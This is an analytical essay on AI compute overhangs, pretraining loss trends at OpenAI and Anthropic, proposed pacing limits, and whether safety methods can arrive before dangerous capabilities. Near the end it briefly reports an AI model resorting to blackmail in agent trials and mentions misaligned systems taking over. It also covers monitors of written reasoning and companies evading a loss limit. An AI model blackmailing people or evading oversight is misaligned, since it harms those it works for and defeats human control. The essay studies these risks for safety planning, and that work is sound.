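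Some of the 22 points came from added compute rather than from abilities GPT-4o already had. OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and o3 uses more for each answer because it reasons at length. But developers could do all this with the chips they had. DeepSeek matched the o1 preview within 130 days, much less time than it takes to build a data center. The hardware schedule therefore does little to cancel a head start on an idea like this. Christiano also describes a capability overhang when he warns that progress without RLHF would have been slower and then more abrupt.

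### Why a later discovery brings a bigger jump

A compute overhang usually takes longer to use up because the developer has to train a new model. The overhang also grows while everyone waits for the idea.

Example – The same method found after one year or after three

Suppose training runs above a certain size always fail, so extra chips add nothing. The chips available for a single run grow fourfold each year, and a new method would let developers use all of them. The last two columns show the largest run that works, compared with today's.

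| Years from now | Chips available | Method found after one year | Method found after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 256 |

If researchers find the method after one year, training runs grow fourfold at once and then fourfold each year. If they find it after three years, runs grow 64-fold at once.

The early discovery gives a two-year head start. A model that needs 4 times today's compute arrives two years sooner, and one that needs 16 times arrives one year sooner. A model that needs 64 times or more arrives on the same date either way.

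In the simple model with scarce compute, an idea that doubled efficiency saved at most 3.3 months, however long the head start, because ordinary progress would soon have made up the difference. With unused compute, there is no ordinary progress to do this, so a two-year head start can save two years. The head start lasts for any capability that the unused chips could already support, but washes out for capabilities that need chips nobody has made yet.

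Real overhangs are less extreme. Old methods usually keep improving a little, which reduces the time saved. A company also can't put all its chips into one run on the day of the discovery, and the run takes months. Outsiders would therefore see a steep climb over several models instead of a single jump.

### Use up the slack early, or leave it alone?

Some people concerned about AI risk used to argue for advancing AI quickly because of the overhang of unused compute. If the best AI systems always need a large part of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of powerful, fast-thinking AIs. In the example, models using 4, 16 and 64 times today's compute would arrive one year apart, so the world could adapt to each. Altman made this argument in 2023.

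Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superhuman AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website answers the argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* The main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual by human standards but too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needs much of the world's compute might be just clever enough to design better algorithms and chips. Thousands of smarter AIs could soon follow, even if nobody had left any hardware unused.

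There is a lot of room for such efficiency improvements. A person runs on about 100 watts, so a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 10 million human bodies.

A second overhang can appear when training ends, because a model may need far more compute to train than to run.

Example – From one training run to a million copies

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP over two months. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. In the next two months, the same chips could do enough arithmetic for 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which would keep about 10 million copies running continuously at ten tokens a second. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run about a million copies.

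The website's other objection applies even if intelligence has no thresholds. Nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want. Yudkowsky and Soares think solving this takes work that researchers have to do one step after another, and building stronger AIs as early as possible does not give them the time to do it.

The threshold objection shows that using every chip does not guarantee gradual progress, but it doesn't show that leaving slack is safe. According to Larsen and colleagues, an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time gained by delay. They add that people may never use the slack, because limits on AI might last or governments might lift them slowly. In the example, waiting is certain to give the world two more years at today's level, while the 64-fold jump happens only if someone finds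 the method and nothing prevents its use.

A single researcher has a weaker reason to wait than a government or a group of companies. If another group would find the method in year three anyway, a researcher who stays silent delays it by two years but makes the resulting jump much larger. An agreement among all developers could also control what happens in year three.

### OpenAI's seven-week year

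Outsiders can look for an overhang in OpenAI's published loss data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it used to in a year.

Under the simple scaling law, L = a × C⁻ᵇ, steady growth in effective compute makes the loss fall by the same percentage each year, so the fall in absolute terms should slowly shrink. A faster fall means that the effective compute going into pretraining has started to grow faster. How much faster depends on b, which OpenAI has not published for this data:

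| Assumed b | Growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth since then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6-fold a year | about 43-fold a year |
| 0.1 | 1.3-fold a year | about 6.6-fold a year |

These figures assume a typical loss of 0.9 before the break and 0.83 after it. Earlier examples assumed 12-fold growth. OpenAI's pretraining grew far more slowly than that before 2026 for either value of b, and it has grown faster than that since then only if b is small. So the slow years need explaining at least as much as the fast ones.

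The measurement may explain part of the pattern, and not only because the code sample is small. The loss also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher, which would hide two years of improvement at the old rate. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests the chart may not correct for this, but doubts that its overall shape is an artifact. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

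Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

### METR's hypothesis and gw's backlog

METR also had to explain why broader measures of capability stayed on trend when the loss did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a December 5 note that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The loss scores one token at a time, so it doesn't measure how much a model gains from a long chain of reasoning. METR offers this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

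OpenAI's history fits the hypothesis fairly well. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in capabilities to 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. OpenAI may then have gained less from reasoning and more from pretraining in 2026, making its total progress steadier. In that case, pretraining and reasoning alternated as the main source of gains, as in the displacement example, where finding one idea early delays another.

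A LessWrong user explains the break in the loss itself. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks publicly known events account for most of it:

1. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements.
2. It solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
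3. It then used up a compute overhang by training a few larger models, possibly at overlapping times.

The dates allow for this explanation. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put a very large run at three to four months. gw calls the explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is true, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

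The backlog also seems large enough to have produced the break. If the exponent b is 0.05, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's takes about 31 times the effective compute, and two years of 12-fold annual growth would provide 144 times. Both the exponent and the growth rate are assumptions, so this shows only that a backlog could have been the cause.

AI systems that speed up research could have produced a similar break. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they are already doing this at Anthropic, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the company's acceleration to AI. If a backlog of unused compute caused the break, the loss should start falling more slowly in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas faster research should keep it falling quickly. OpenAI's unreleased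 November model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the fall had not visibly slowed by then.

### Anthropic's curve has a gentler bend

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss of his own company's models, including some that it has not released:

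| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

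The two companies measure loss on their own data and in their own units. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains, only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Percentage changes remove the difference in units, though not the difference in the text. Taking April 2026 as the dividing line for Anthropic gives these rough rates:

| Models | Yearly fall in loss before | Yearly fall since |
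|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, METR's fit | 2% | 19% |
| Anthropic, with internal models | 7% | 18% |
| Anthropic, released models only | 7% | about 10% |

The decline in Anthropic's loss has sped up much less than OpenAI's, by a factor of about two and a half with the internal models and perhaps one and a half without them. The difference comes mainly from the earlier years, when Anthropic kept improving its pretraining and OpenAI hardly did. If new chips or AI-assisted research had caused most of OpenAI's speedup, Anthropic should show a similar one, unless it gained much less from them. The comparison therefore favors a cause within OpenAI, such as the backlog gw describes, though each curve has only a handful of recent points.

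Anthropic also did not depend on enormous training runs. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100 chips very roughly two months. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $430 million, or 0.6% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in purchase and lease obligations for the year after September 2026.

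Anthropic could probably have paid for much larger runs, which looks like a compute overhang, but its other chips are busy. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capabilities, but compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all need it. A scarcity of compute seems to have limited Anthropic's research more than it limited the size of the final run. A researcher who brought the company a tested method could have improved its next model without waiting for new chips.

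### Which explanations favor washing out

The possible causes of OpenAI's break have different implications for a head start:

| Cause of the break | Effect of finding a pretraining idea earlier |
|---|---|
| OpenAI received the chips for larger runs in 2026 | Little, if the idea needed those chips |
| Two years of ideas waited for a solution to the scaling problem | None for most of the ideas, but an earlier solution would have brought the jump forward |
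| Pretraining took over from reasoning as the source of gains | Mostly a change in the order of discoveries |
| AI systems sped up the research | Possibly a lasting gain, if the idea led to better AI researchers sooner |
| OpenAI's measurement is misleading | Unknown |

The backlog fits the evidence best, and it suggests that some head starts wash out while others may last. If someone at OpenAI had found a better way to filter pretraining data in mid-2024 instead of mid-2025, the company's large models would have improved in 2026 either way. That head start would have washed out, though not because of a shortage of chips. But if OpenAI had solved its scaling problem a year earlier, it could have trained stronger base models up to a year earlier, with somewhat fewer chips.

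The effect on the field would have been smaller. Anthropic was improving its pretraining throughout, so a stronger OpenAI model in 2025 would have advanced the frontier only by OpenAI's margin over its competitors. The companies might also have spent less effort on reasoning models.

A safety researcher who wants to know whether an idea will speed up AI should therefore ask what else has to happen before anyone can use it. If the idea can't be used until another problem is solved, a head start on it does little. If it solves the problem that is holding up other work, AI progress can speed up by the full length of the head start, and the hardware schedule won't cancel that gain.

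### Improving methods while a limit holds

Companies could also create an overhang on purpose. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries developers would spend the time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues share this worry and expect unused algorithmic progress to build up. They warn that a company could use it to catch up very quickly once the limit ended, or that others could steal it in the meantime. They still favor the proposal because it would allow more time.

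For pretraining ideas, a limit on loss has much the same effect as a fixed hardware schedule.

Example – An idea found during a one-year limit

Suppose developers agree not to go below today's loss for a year. Their algorithms still improve threefold and their compute grows fourfold, so when the limit ends they have 12 times the effective compute and return to the old trend. In the third month, a researcher finds an idea that doubles efficiency.

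| When others would have found the idea | Effect on models after the limit |
|---|---|
| Month 9 | None |
| Month 18 | Models due in the next six months arrive up to 3.3 months early |
| Never | All later models arrive 3.3 months early |

With the idea, developers have 24 times today's effective compute, instead of 12 times, on the day the limit ends. If others would have found the idea by then, developers would have had 24 times anyway.

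Developers might fall short of the old trend because some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large runs, and under the limit developers could not find out which. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. If that research stopped completely, developers in the example would have only four times the effective compute when the limit ended. A company or government outside the agreement would remain a danger because it could use a published idea immediately.

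A limit on loss does not cover post-training ideas. Kaplan expects developers to respond to such a limit by applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. A head start on a method like RLHF would therefore keep its effect during the limit, and that effect might grow as companies moved researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training.

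Developers could also evade the limit. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z in the test, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate declines near the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company can make it look worse with almost no harm to its business.

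If governments instead capped every training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could make progress only through better methods, and early ideas would be more valuable. An idea that doubles efficiency would save 7.6 months instead of 3.3, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, so the cap might not slow progress much.

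Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research compute as well. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises to 51%. The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The cut reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3, which equals about ten months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Researchers could test fewer ideas, so fewer would pile up than under a limit on loss, and an idea that arrived with convincing test results would become more valuable. But the company would keep the chips, and could move them back to capabilities work within weeks of the limit ending.

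A delay can wash out in the same way as a head start. In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If chips and methods keep improving at the 12-fold rate, effective compute will grow by about a third in six weeks, and Anthropic could train a correspondingly stronger model when it starts. The delay would therefore mainly affect models due in the next few months, unless the company also slowed its research on new methods.

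## Whether the order of discoveries matters for safety

Even if the hardware schedule sets the date of powerful AI and no early idea can move it, people can still affect what else exists on that date. A safety method might be ready or still a year away, and researchers might have studied similar AI systems for years or never have seen one.

### Protective technology before dangerous technology

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective, but that they can affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He named the resulting strategy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example,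 vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

Considering the order of discoveries doesn't always favor delaying AI. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to come before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that superintelligence could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

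In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. They describe three kinds of protective technology. Most of the established examples below come from Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which builds on their paper. The AI examples are only illustrations.

| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Established example | Possible AI example |
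|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons | Training that makes a model more honest |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the technology | Vaccines against engineered viruses | Software that repairs security flaws before AI hackers find them |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels | A narrow program in place of a general agent |

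The strategy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Encryption is an easy case. Cryptographers know that large quantum computers would break most current encryption, so they are developing replacements in advance. Sandberg expects more difficulty with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is one of these, so researchers will often be unsure whether an idea is protective or dangerous.

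Protective work also needs less agreement than restraint does. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of deciding to develop a technology. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. Restraint on a dangerous technology fails if even one group develops it, whereas a protective technology needs only one group to develop it, even if the other nine wrongly ignore it.

### Why a fixed date makes order more important

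A safety project that also makes AI more capable can change the order of discoveries and shorten the time left before advanced AI arrives. If compute and hardware schedules fix the arrival date, the project can change only the order.

Example – A safety method that is due six months too late

Suppose powerful AI is due in January 2031, and a safety method it needs is due in July 2031. A research project would bring the method forward by a year but would also improve AI capabilities.

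| | Method ready | Powerful AI arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | July 2031 | January 2031 | Method 6 months late |
| Project, fixed date | July 2030 | January 2031 | Method 6 months early |
| Project brings AI forward by 8 months | July 2030 | May 2030 | Method 2 months late |

In the last row the project narrows the gap without closing it, and all other safety work loses eight months.

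A fixed date also means that nobody can gain time by holding back a capabilities idea, so safety researchers can do little besides change the order of discoveries. If companies have the compute to test only a limited number of ideas, an idea that arrives early displaces another, so researchers may be changing the order unintentionally.

### Losing a year now and regaining half a year later

In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano weighed time lost now against time regained later. If AI becomes a year better overnight, the world loses a year with AI at today's level. He estimated that it regains half of that year later on, when AI is more capable and the danger is closer. The world breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much as a present one.

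With other values, the net effect of losing one year is

net effect = g × v − 1

where g is the number of years regained later and v is the value of a later year, counted in present years. The world breaks even when v = 1 ÷ g.

| Years regained (g) | Break-even value of v | Net effect if v = 1 | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.75 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
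| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +3.5 |
| 1 (fixed date) | 1 | 0 | +1 | +4 |

If the date is fixed, the world regains the whole year, so the trade is worthwhile as long as later time is even slightly more valuable. If the world regains none of the year, the trade is a loss no matter how valuable later time is.

Christiano gave two main reasons for a high v. As the risks become more immediate, people invest more in safety, and safety research becomes far more useful. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average difference was smaller. If v were 10, regaining five weeks for each lost year would break even.

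He still did not favor acceleration. He guessed that faster progress had gone from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that by 2023 it was probably harmful overall. If only time counts and g is one half, that implies v is below 2. He also thought he was fairly likely to change his mind later, because safety work in 2023 might turn out to have mattered very little.

AI systems that do safety research could also make later time more valuable. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that even if AIs do most of the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have. (Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.)

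Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence supports moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full use. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the best delay is often months or a few years. It is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress soon lowers the risk anyway and very slow progress means waiting achieves little. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, sees the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The model counts only people alive now, most of whom would otherwise die within decades, which builds in a reason for haste. Its support for a late pause suggests a high v, but only if developers actually pause.

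The main reason for a low v is that some research takes a long time no matter how many people work on it. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) illustrates this with an alignment problem that takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them in five-year pieces, many at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also be done at the same time but take 25 years each, because every step within a piece depends on the one before. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, researchers fail even if they finish the other 900 person-years.

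Whether a two-year jump in AI progress is fatal in this example depends on g. If the world regains none of those two years, 24 years are left, which is too few. If it regains one, 25 are left, which is just enough. If the date is fixed, all 26 remain. A fixed date therefore largely answers Soares's objection, although it doesn't help if the work needed more than 26 years anyway.

For work of this kind, a year of work later is worth no more than a year now. A commenter pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineers can divide their work more easily. The value of v therefore depends partly on how much of alignment is still a theoretical problem. Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that work is worth more early if it sets a field's direction, helps it grow or has many consecutive steps, but that people who are far from a problem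 can't see it clearly and may work on the wrong thing.

The trade has become less attractive since Christiano described it. As powerful AI gets closer, the present becomes the valuable late period, so v falls toward 1. Time regained after the dangerous system arrives is worth nothing, so someone who expects powerful AI in 2028 has little reason to give up a year in 2026 for half a year later.

### A safety method can exist before anyone needs it

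Nuclear weapons show what can happen when a safety method comes late. The United States began using permissive action links, code locks that prevent unauthorized use, in the 1960s, more than 15 years after the first nuclear weapons. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed the locks for many years after they became mandatory, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often do little.

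*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* applies the question to AI systems that do research. It describes two scenarios:

- In 2030, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster. Alignment research depends on new concepts and gives less clear signs of success, so it speeds up much only in 2032. By then it is far behind.
- In 2030, AI helps researchers solve key safety problems. Capabilities research still has to wait for much more compute, so it does not speed up until 2032, after the solutions exist.

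The second scenario is safer, and it is also the one in which compute limits capabilities research most. But the post forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up first. Its author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed the area up more easily. These are the averages for the two factors with the largest weights:

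| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of success or failure | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Little dependence on compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| All seven factors, weighted | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The scores combine the author's judgments with those of three AI models, and the author spent only about a week on the forecast. The weights also matter a lot, since the two kinds of research would tie if the weight for compute were about 5.4 instead of 2.5. The forecast therefore gives little reason to expect the first scenario if compute limits capabilities research very tightly.

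One commenter gave another reason to doubt the forecast. When AI systems can do tasks that take a week, a company may need weeks to find out whether a new version is better, unless it finds a quicker test that predicts the result. But many areas of alignment research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours.

Companies could influence which kind of research speeds up first. The post suggests that a company could apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Others want to improve the abilities that safety research needs most. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, for example, want AI to be able to automate safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones. Wei Dai suggests improving AI systems' strategic judgment so they might recognize the danger of rapid self-improvement and help people arrange a pause, but he warns that misaligned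 systems could use the same skill to take over.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research. AI systems are poor at messy conceptual problems and at questions whose answers nobody can check, and fixing this would probably speed up both. The post cites chain-of-thought prompting as a warning, because it looked like a minor trick but helped lead to reasoning models. Even an AI that is good at alignment research would be of little use if people couldn't trust it. The post therefore recommends working on alignment directly.

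The objection is weaker if the date is fixed, because the general speedup then doesn't shorten the time available. It remains strong if AI researchers can make progress without new chips. The effect is also hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that scores on popular benchmarks are highly correlated with model scale. A better score on a "safety" benchmark may therefore mean only that the model is more capable, not that safety has advanced relative to capabilities.

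### Researchers can study systems like the dangerous ones

If reasoning models come before much larger models, researchers can study reasoning while AI is still fairly weak. In 2024, OpenAI used o1 to develop deliberative alignment, a method in which the model reasons about written safety rules before it answers. If reasoning training had come several years later, it might have appeared first in a far more capable model, leaving less time to test such methods.

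How much the order of discoveries matters depends on whether safety research needs capable models. Anthropic gave the need to study frontier models as a major reason for its existence. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano noted that most follow-ups to RLHF did not work very well on GPT-3. But many researchers think that theory and smaller models are enough for much of the important work, and that waiting for advanced AI before trying to align it is reckless.

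Published research provides some evidence. In an analysis of 477 safety papers and posts, nearly all from 2019 to 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol judged how far each main result depended on a frontier model:

| Role of AI models in the main result | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| No experiments on AI models needed | 12.4% |
| Models behind the frontier were enough | 52.0% |
| More capable models strengthened the result, but were not essential | 32.9% |
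| A frontier model was necessary | 2.7% |

Frontier models were necessary for 7.3% of the most cited papers. The need also varied by field. No theory papers required a frontier model, but 8.9% of papers on controlling and monitoring AI did, since a model too weak to get around its safeguards is a poor test of them.

The labels are rough. When a person checked ten of them, five matched exactly and the other five were off by one level. The analysis also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where researchers are most likely to depend on frontier models.

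These results suggest that safety researchers rarely need the best model, but they don't show that the field could have done the same work with the models of 2019. A model that was behind the frontier in 2025 could still be much better than GPT-3. DeepSeek-R1 counted as non-frontier in a 2025 study of AI agents in which it resorted to blackmail in 79% of the main trials. Nobody could have run that experiment on GPT-2. The share of work that didn't need a frontier model also fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, when capable chatbots had become available.

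Reaching a capability earlier can help safety research when it gives researchers their first example of a dangerous behavior. Once they have that example, further capability advances help much less. This supports Christiano's view that the early years of weak AI had limited value, but it is a weak argument for speeding up AI in 2026, when researchers already have reasoning models and agents to study.

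### An early method can fix the paradigm

In its exchange with Christiano, Conjecture argued that large, general language models were not inevitable. Researchers might instead have developed symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, or divided problems into parts for smaller LSTMs to solve. Conjecture considered the current approach one of the worse ones for safety, though better than AI trained purely by reinforcement learning, without language. In its view, the field settled on large language models because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling.

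Early success can keep a technology in place. Sandberg notes that the first technology may attract most of the investment, set the standards others have to follow and shape regulations. If the early GPT models had disappointed, researchers and money might have gone elsewhere.

The usual reply is that scaling made large, general models inevitable. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Conjecture accepted that this might be true but answered that science often doesn't follow the most efficient path.

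The reply is convincing for LSTMs. At the scale of 2023, the Transformer needed an estimated 350 times less compute than the LSTM, which equals more than four years of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Competitors would have had to follow any company that switched. The estimate is weaker evidence about symbolic AI, since nobody has measured what that approach could have done with the same money and talent.

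Conjecture's alternatives would also change the date of powerful AI. If the world had stayed with an approach that needed far more compute, it would have arrived later. The choice of paradigm is therefore only partly a question of the order of discoveries. Choices within a paradigm, such as whether developers build one general agent or several narrow systems, could be easier to change without affecting the date.

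Sandberg discusses the conjecture that people will eventually develop every important technology if research continues. Even if that is true, choosing a safer approach early could matter, because that approach would only have to remain dominant until powerful AI arrives and people have learned to control it.

### When order makes no difference

Order makes little difference when all the ideas arrive well before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose powerful AI is due in 2031 and needs methods X and Y. Researchers could find X in 2027 and Y in 2028, or the other way around. Either way, they have both from 2028, with about three years left to study them together. Order would still matter if they learned something from one method alone in 2027 that they could not have learned later.

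If a safety method must be in use by 2031 and companies need less than two years to adopt it, then having it ready in 2027 instead of 2029 makes no difference to whether they meet that date. If they need three years, the method must be ready by 2028, so only the earlier date is soon enough.

Order also makes no difference when two ideas are useful only together. A program that looks for harmful plans in a model's written reasoning does nothing until a model writes its reasoning down. If the program is ready in 2027 and the model in 2028, monitoring can begin in 2028. If the model is ready in 2027 and the program in 2028, the result is the same as long as the model isn't used until the program is ready. If the company releases the model in 2027, people use it for a year without the monitor.
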